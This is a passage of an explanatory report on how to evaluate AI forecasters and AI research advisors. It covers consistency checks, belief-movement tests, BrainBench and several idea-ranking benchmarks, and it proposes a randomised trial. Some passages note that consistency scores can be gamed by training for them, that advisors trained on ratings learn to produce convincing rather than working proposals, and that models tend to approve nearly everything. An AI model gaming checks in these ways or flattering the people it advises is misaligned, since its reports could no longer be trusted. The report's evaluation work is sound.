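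A single event could also have changed the result. When the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, which they considered moderately plausible, the experts' lead grew. When they rescored them as if a nuclear war had happened, the lead disappeared.

The study still suggests that a short-term record deserves some weight when the forecaster has beaten simple rules on the same subject, the causes at work persist for decades, and accuracy has declined slowly over the intermediate deadlines. A record on next month's elections meets none of these conditions for a forecast about extinction. The 2022 tournament doesn't yet meet them either, since neither group has shown an advantage over the other or over the trend.

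An AI system's skill would also have to carry over from one model to the next, because the developer will replace today's model long before its 25-year forecasts resolve.

Tetlock and colleagues also describe a mistake that an evaluator can catch at once. If an event has a constant and independent chance f of happening each year, its chance of happening at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

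A 1% yearly risk of nuclear war is a risk of about 63% over a century. Some people add up the yearly risks and get 100%, while others average them and stay at 1%. Someone who gives 1% for each year and 1% for the century has made an error whether or not a nuclear war happens by 2100.

### Betting against contradictions

Consistency checks test for errors of this kind automatically. The evaluator asks a model several logically related questions and scores the contradictions between its answers, without waiting for any outcomes. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) presents a benchmark of these checks for language models, including a set of questions that resolve by 2028.

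Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening. A bettor who trusted both numbers would pay 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one contract will pay out, so the bettor spends $1.10 to receive $1 and loses 10 cents whether or not the event happens.

The benchmark measures a contradiction by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the model, which is known as arbitrage. It imagines that the model's probabilities are the opening prices of an automated market whose prices move as people trade. Someone who moves a price from a to p gains ln(p/a) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − a)) if it doesn't. In the example, the best strategy is to move the event's price from 60% down to about 55%, and the opposite event's price from 50% down to about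 45%. This earns about one cent whatever happens. For a probability a for the event and b for its negation, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

A model fails a check if the profit is at least 0.01. The 60% and 50% forecasts give 0.0102, so they only just fail. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%, which is useful for forecasts of rare catastrophes. Forecasts of 5% for an event and 99% for its negation add up to only 104%, but give a profit of 0.016.

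The main checks cover the basic rules of probability:

| Check | Rule | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 60% and 50% |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words gets the same answer | 20%, then 35% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | 30% for a Mars landing by 2030, 20% by 2035 |
| And/or | A plus B equals "both" plus "either" | 40% and 30%, but 10% for both and 80% for either |
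| Conditional | "Both" equals A times B given A | 50% and 40%, but 35% for both |
| Expected evidence | A equals the weighted average of A given B and A given not-B | 20% overall, but 10% with a treaty and 15% without |

Paleka and colleagues found that models with better consistency scores tended to have better Brier scores on questions with known outcomes. This makes the checks a useful early warning of poor forecasting, particularly for a model that contradicts itself often. But more capable models will generally be better at both logic and forecasting, so even a strong correlation across a wide range of models might be little help in telling which of two leading models forecasts better. The correlation also may not hold for forecasts about 2100, because Paleka and colleagues measured it on questions that had already resolved.

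#### What a contradiction proves

A contradiction proves some error. If the model replaced its forecasts of 60% for an event and 50% for its opposite with 55% and 45%, its average Brier score on the two questions would improve by 0.0025 whether or not the event happened. In general, the guaranteed improvement for this check is a quarter of the squared gap between the forecasts' sum and 100%. By comparison, giving 90% to an event whose probability is 70% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.04, sixteen times the improvement in the example, and the check can't detect this error if the forecast for the opposite is 10%.

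A forecaster can therefore be perfectly coherent and badly wrong. Suppose an event has a true chance of 10%:

| Forecaster | Event | Opposite | Guaranteed profit against it | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 90% | 10% | 0 | 0.73 |
| Incoherent | 20% | 90% | 0.020 | 0.095 |

The incoherent forecaster is far more accurate, even though it fails the check. A model could base its forecasts on a detailed conspiracy theory and still pass every check in the benchmark, as long as it worked out the theory's consequences correctly. A model that answers 50% to every question passes all the checks listed above except the conditional one, which it fails because 50% times 50% is 25%, not 50%.

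Developers could also train models directly for consistency. A program can ask a model for the probability of an event and subtract it from 1 to get the probability that the event won't happen, which gives a perfect score on the negation check without improving the original forecast. The checks are more informative when the developer hasn't optimised for them and the evaluator asks the related questions in separate conversations.

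### How much a forecaster should change its mind

A forecast for 2100 can change many times before the outcome is known, and the changes can reveal errors. A rational forecaster can't expect to raise its forecast later. If it expects to say 40% next month, it should say 40% now. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) turn this principle into a test of how much forecasts should move in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*.

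"Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating" defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, and uncertainty at probability p as p(1 − p). If a rational forecaster starts at p and follows the question until it resolves, movement should average p(1 − p).

Suppose someone will toss two fair coins and the question is whether both will land heads. The forecast starts at 25%, so its expected movement is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first coin lands heads and the second tails, the forecast goes from 25% to 50% to 0%, and its movement is

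0.25² + 0.50² = 0.3125.

That is well above 0.1875, although every step was correct. The other paths make up the difference:

| Coins | Forecasts | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| Average | | 0.1875 |

No single path has the expected movement, so an evaluator who saw only one would learn almost nothing unless its movement was very large. Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.69, which would take about 270 swings of ten percentage points. Very small movement on a single path never proves anything, because there may have been no surprises on that question. For example, a politician who will win unless they make a gaffe may become slightly more likely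 to win every day until the election.

Many paths are more informative than one, but the bounds that hold for every kind of question are wide. For 200 independent questions that start at 50%, a rational forecaster's total movement should average 50 and will fall between 14.6 and 85.4 at least 95% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin's main test gives a narrower range by averaging the differences over many forecasts and using the ordinary statistics of averages. They recommend it only when the total movement in the data is at least 3.

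#### Testing questions that are still open

The test is particularly useful for slow questions because it doesn't need the outcome. Over any period, expected movement should equal the expected fall in uncertainty. After the first coin, the forecast is either 50% or 0%, and it has moved by 0.0625 either way. Uncertainty rises from 0.1875 to 0.25 if the forecast is 50%, and falls to 0 if it is 0%. The average fall is also 0.0625, so a forecaster would pass after one coin. An evaluator could likewise test how a model's forecasts about 2100 change between 2026 and 2028.

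Too much movement suggests that a forecaster overreacts to news or forgets what it already knew. Too little suggests that it underreacts, or that it favours evidence for its existing view. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved about 20% more than they should have, and people who revised too much on one event tended to do so on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came close to passing the test once the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

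A forecaster can pass this test and still be inaccurate. Someone who gives the same 25% forecast for 2100 every month shows no movement and no fall in uncertainty, so they pass for as long as the question stays open, whether the true chance is 25% or 0.1%. The test also misses errors in any move that starts from exactly 50%. Someone who always moved from 50% to 75% would pass, even though they should have said 75% from the start.

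#### Language models that talk themselves into it

This test is hard to apply to language models because the same model often gives different answers to the same question. Suppose a model's daily forecasts vary at random with a standard deviation of five percentage points. That variation alone adds 0.005 of movement per day on average. After 50 days the total is 0.25, the most movement a rational forecaster should expect between a question's opening and its resolution. Augenblick and Rabin argue that random error this large may be a fault worth detecting, but an evaluator who wants to know how the model responds to news should average many answers each day.

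*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same principle to a model's reasoning. The evaluator records the probability a model gives immediately and the one it gives after reasoning at length or reading evidence. A regression across many questions tests whether the first answer predicts the direction of the change. A rational forecaster's first answer shouldn't predict this, so the slope should be zero. A positive slope means the model tends to become more confident in its first answer, which the paper calls belief entrenchment.

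If a model typically moves from 70% to 80% and from 30% to 20%, for example, the slope is 0.5. One such change could be a sensible response to good evidence, but the pattern means that the model's conclusions were predictable from its starting forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin's test would also detect this pattern, because each change adds only 0.01 of movement while uncertainty falls by 0.05, which is too little movement for that gain in confidence.

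Random variation has the opposite effect on this score. A first answer that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one, which makes the slope negative. If a model's underlying forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across questions and its first answers have random errors of 10 points, the errors alone would produce a slope of −0.2. A moderately entrenched but erratic model could therefore score close to zero. A model that gives the same wrong answer before and after thinking could also score close to zero.

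## AI research advisors: predicting which ideas and experiments work

Research advice often contains no probabilities, and without them neither consistency checks nor Brier scores can be used. An AI system might just tell a laboratory to drop one project, start another or run a cheaper pilot first. The payoff may take years to arrive, and the laboratory never learns what a dropped project would have produced, whereas an election happens whatever anyone forecast. Researchers have avoided some of these problems by turning research judgement into many small questions with quick answers.

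### Why a good success rate proves little

Suppose two AI advisors each recommend ten projects and reject ten, and someone could see how all of them would turn out:

| Advisor | Recommended projects that succeed | Rejected projects that would have succeeded | Extra successes from the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 |
| B | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 |

Advisor A works in a field where most projects succeed, and its advice made no difference. Advisor B works in a hard field, and its advice tripled the number of successes. A laboratory that follows the advice sees only the success rate with it, which makes A look far better.

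Laboratories also tend to follow only the advice they like. Suppose an advisor recommends 100 proposals at random from a pool in which 30% would succeed, and the laboratory's scientists pursue 40 of them, including 24 of the 30 that would succeed. The followed advice then succeeds 60% of the time, twice the rate in the pool, but only because the scientists chose well. A respected advisor's favourites may also get the best staff and the most time, which would raise their success rate even if the advisor had chosen them at random.

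### Choosing the better of two ideas

An evaluator can see how two competing ideas both turned out by asking about ideas that somebody has already tested. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of AI research ideas, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. The task was to predict which idea did better on most of a set of benchmarks. Both ideas in a pair came from the same conference paper, so the comparison was reasonably fair.

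Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and combined it with a tool that finds and summarises related papers. This system chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 test pairs. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 was right about half the time. They asked each question twice, with the ideas in a different order, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so a model that guessed afresh each time would score only 25%.

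For comparison, 25 experts in language processing judged 45 of the pairs, with five experts on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%). The margin, which Wen and colleagues call large, is only seven pairs. If the system's errors were unrelated to the experts', the two would disagree on about 23 pairs, and two equally good forecasters who disagreed that often would finish at least seven pairs apart about 21% of the time. Taking the best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were known, gives 27 right.

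Wen and colleagues took several precautions against leaks. Every test pair included an idea published after GPT-4.1's stated training cutoff, the summaries left out all results, and the search tool returned only papers from before the cutoff. But earlier backtests showed that stated cutoffs and date filters can both fail. The search tool used Exa, whose date filter leaked the most in the test by Tao and colleagues, although research papers probably change less after publication than news pages do.

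The best protection was a test on 35 new ideas that researchers had carried out for another study and not put online. The system made 33 comparisons between a new idea and an existing method, and got 21 right (63.6%). Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about 8% of the time. If the existing method won 21 of the comparisons, always choosing it would also have scored 63.6%, so the result is weak evidence of skill.

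Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar result with a much smaller model. After training on benchmark leaderboards, it chose the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. But the training and test ideas in this comparison came from the same years, so the model could have learned which techniques did well in that period.

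Both datasets consist mainly of ideas that somebody thought worth publishing. Many of a laboratory's proposals would fail and never appear in a paper, and an advisor that can rank published methods may not be able to spot them.

### BrainBench

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier test, which used 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. For each one, neuroscientists wrote a second version with a different result, for example by changing "increases" to "decreases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions. Test-takers had to pick the real abstract. A language model's choice was the version whose text it gave the higher probability.

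The models averaged 81.4%, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Counting only the neuroscientists in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on each question raised the human average to 66.2%. The remaining gap of about 15 points over 200 questions is too large to be luck.

Memorisation is also unlikely to explain the models' results. They did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, and a standard test for memorised text found no sign of it. Luo and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out the test abstracts, and it still beat the human experts.

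It is less clear that BrainBench measures the ability to predict experiments. Scientists write an abstract after they know the result, so the way they introduce the study may hint at what they found. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they were using the rest of the abstract, but they could have been understanding the methods or picking up these hints. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on backward text also excelled at BrainBench, and concluded that language models are general pattern learners. Predictions can be useful without human-like reasoning, but a scientist planning a study has no finished abstract to show the model, and BrainBench doesn't test how well models predict without one.

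### What happened when experts carried out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether a proposal that looks good leads to good research. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea for a language-model project. Human experts had written 19 ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote short papers about them. 58 expert reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas had come from, wrote 181 reviews.

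Other experts had already rated the proposals in an earlier study. The table compares the average ratings out of 10 before and after the work, and gives the correlation between an idea's two ratings:

| Rating | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after | Correlation, human ideas | Correlation, AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | 5.78, 4.73 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
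| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | 5.65, 3.90 | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | 6.00, 4.13 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | 5.38, 3.41 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on all four ratings, but their final scores were lower on all four. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores, but the final difference between the two groups wasn't significant when each project counted as one observation.

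The experts predicted the average effectiveness of human ideas almost perfectly, but their ratings had almost no correlation with which ideas worked, so they would have helped a laboratory very little in choosing between two of these proposals. The samples are small, though, and with 24 ideas a correlation of 0.17 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.25 to 0.54, so the ratings may have had some predictive value.

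Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed they would succeed. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Afterwards, almost all reviewers considered how well the method had worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high costs. Six of the AI proposals included studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. Excluding those six proposals didn't change the conclusions.

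Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model and all the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, so current systems may write better proposals. Judging advice by its plausibility is still risky. A laboratory that picked the most impressive proposals would have favoured the AI's and probably ended up with slightly worse projects. A developer who trained an advisor on such ratings would be teaching it to write convincing proposals, whether or not the ideas worked.

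Some recent tests still use expert opinion as the correct answer because the outcomes are too hard to check, so a high score would show that an advisor shares the experts' taste, but not that its advice works. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the experts' preference 60% of the time, give or take about ten points, while other researchers agreed an estimated 77% of the time. The experts' agreement was 53% before they discussed the proposals, and it rose that high only after the discussion and after Baig and colleagues kept the clearest cases.

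*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly used reviewers' scores to label 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), which reviews this work, describes models as strongly biased towards approval. An advisor that approves nearly every proposal doesn't help a laboratory choose the few projects it can run.

### Running the rejected experiments too

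Many AI experiments are cheap enough that an evaluator can run every option, including those the advisor rejected. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, did this with an agent that writes machine-learning programs. At each step the agent proposed 15 versions of a program, and a second model chose which one to run. The researchers compared this with a random choice and with running all 15 and keeping the best:

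| How the agent chose | Average score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 0% |
| A model read the proposals | 0.711 | 42% |
| A model also ran short pilots | 0.729 | 70% |
| Ran all 15 and kept the best | 0.748 | 100% |

The last column is a skill score relative to random choice, which is more informative than a success rate because it shows how much there was to gain. The improvement was statistically significant but not very dependable. On a randomly chosen task, a run with either kind of advice beat a run without it only about 59% of the time.

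Giving an advisor past results can help more than using a better model. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues used records of 2,653 experiments on training and running language models, which took 171,862 GPU-hours. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much each change would help. The rank correlation between its predictions and the results averaged 0.51 across five settings, and rose to 0.77 when the model could read records of other experiments from the same setting. When it picked three candidates out of 16, access to these records reduced the average shortfall from the best candidate by 58%.

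#### Against human experts

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that a current model can choose experiments better than people. They wrote eight new AI research tasks and kept them secret. On each task, the model or human expert proposed experiments one at a time. The same AI agent always wrote the code and reported the results, so differences in coding ability didn't matter. The 24 experts included people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

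The multiplier is the computing time an expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needs to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost $282 per run, against $9,123 for an expert. The interval is wide mainly because Opus 5.5 attempted only seven tasks and results differed greatly between them, so more runs on the same tasks would not narrow it much.

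These tasks came with a fixed goal and a quick, reliable score after each experiment, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, an earlier model's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not significant. The models also didn't have to decide which problems were worth solving.

Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. They repeated 24 experiments nine times each to estimate how much results vary by chance, which limits how accurate any forecaster could be. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of simply predicting the previous score and that limit. Researchers can't measure this limit for events they can't repeat, such as elections.

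#### Judging their own proposals

Kanke let the models choose the questions as well. Six leading models read seven new papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments in sets of five. For each experiment, a model set a threshold and gave the probability that the result would pass it. It also ranked the five experiments in each set by merit. Another AI agent then attempted every experiment, regardless of rank.

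The models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, better than the 0.240 from forecasting the base rate. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five proposals, forecast about as well, so the models' own reading and literature searches gave them no measurable advantage.

Each model set its own thresholds for whether an experiment passed, which makes the scores hard to compare. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.120 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.222 (lower is better), but only 20% of Astra's experiments passed, compared with 55% of Fable's. Forecasting those pass rates for every experiment would have scored 0.160 and 0.248. Astra improved on its pass-rate score by 0.040 and Fable by 0.026, so Astra was still the better forecaster by this standard, but its lead was about 0.014 instead of 0.10. Across all six models, forecasting each model's own pass rate would have scored about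 0.218, so nearly half of the improvement over the base rate could come from knowing how strict the thresholds were.

The rankings were less useful. In 38% of sets, a model's top-ranked experiment was the one that three AI auditors later valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But choosing the experiment the model had written down first did about as well. The auditors judged the experiments after seeing the results, and there was no human comparison, so the 38% may partly reflect preferences that AI models share.

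### A trial that could measure an advisor

A laboratory could combine the best parts of these studies in a randomised trial:

1. The laboratory lists proposals it could afford, and defines success for each one along with an early milestone.
2. Before any work starts, the advisor records which proposals it would pursue and the probability that each will reach its milestone and succeed.
3. A lottery decides which proposals go ahead, including some that the advisor rejected.
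4. The teams get equal budgets and don't know what the advisor recommended.
5. Graders who don't know either score every project, and count abandoned ones as failures.

The lottery funds some rejected proposals, and their results show how the other rejected ones would have done on average. A laboratory that wants to fund fewer rejected proposals can give them a 20% chance of funding and recommended ones an 80% chance. To estimate how the whole list would have done, it counts each funded proposal 1.25 times if it was recommended and five times if it was rejected. The estimate is still unbiased, but it is noisier because it depends on a few rejected proposals.

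This trial shows whether the advisor can tell good proposals from bad ones, but not whether it does so better than the laboratory's own scientists, who may reject the same ones. To test that, the scientists also record their choices, and when these differ from the advisor's, a coin flip decides whose choice the laboratory follows. If the two sides agree on 12 of 20 projects, only the other eight provide evidence about which chooses better.

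### What a year of projects can reveal

Suppose the laboratory completes 20 projects a year, half of them recommended and half rejected, and 30% of the rejected ones succeed. For an 80% chance of detecting the advisor's advantage in a two-sided test at the 5% level, it would need roughly:

| Success rate of recommended projects | Projects needed | Years at 20 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 706 | 35 |
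| 50% | 180 | 9 |
| 60% | 78 | 4 |
| 80% | 24 | just over 1 |

In one year, the trial could reliably detect an advisor's effect only if more than 80% of the projects it recommended succeeded. An advisor that raised the success rate from 30% to 40% would be very valuable, but nobody could demonstrate that improvement within a normal career.

Grading projects on a finer scale helps somewhat. Individual review scores in the study by Si and colleagues had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so 20 projects could be enough to detect a difference of about 1.9 points on the ten-point scale. That is roughly the difference between a clear rejection and a score just below a major conference's acceptance threshold. The human ideas scored only 0.56 points higher than the AI ideas, and confirming a gap that small could take about 220 projects. The 43 projects completed in the study took about 4,400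 hours of work.

Recording probabilities doesn't make a sample this small sufficient either. By the earlier calculation, it takes at least 84 independent questions, or more than four years of projects, to detect that a forecaster gives 90% to events that happen 70% of the time.

#### Milestones and smaller experiments

Early milestones provide results sooner, and Foster and colleagues show how informative those results can be. Models that only read two proposed programs picked the better one 65–69% of the time. Accuracy rose to 79% after five minutes of pilot experiments and to 84% after four hours.

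A milestone that imperfectly predicts success makes the advisor's advantage look smaller. Suppose 80% of eventual successes reach the milestone, but so do 20% of eventual failures. An advisor that raises the success rate from 30% to 50% then raises the milestone rate only from 38% to 50%. Detecting this smaller difference takes about 530 projects, compared with 180 if final success is measured directly, though each result may arrive years sooner. The milestone must also be equally reliable for recommended and rejected projects; otherwise, an advisor that favours projects with quick early results would look better than it is.

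Citations are a convenient milestone because they are easy to count. *TastyBench* found that models were bad at predicting how quickly papers would gather citations, but it also suggests that citation speed may be a flawed measure of a project's value.

Another option is to test the advisor on much smaller projects. Proposing and running Kanke's 415 experiments cost about $1,600, not counting the AI judges and auditors. They provide less evidence than 415 independent projects, because they came from only seven papers and the models often proposed the same idea. On one paper, all eight sets from the four larger models began with the same check. Each experiment was also limited to 45 minutes, and an advisor that chooses short experiments well may not be good at choosing a five-year programme.

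For longer projects, laboratories could pool their results. Ten laboratories running the same trial could complete 200 projects in a year, enough to detect a rise from 30% to 50%, provided they all kept the same version of the advisor.
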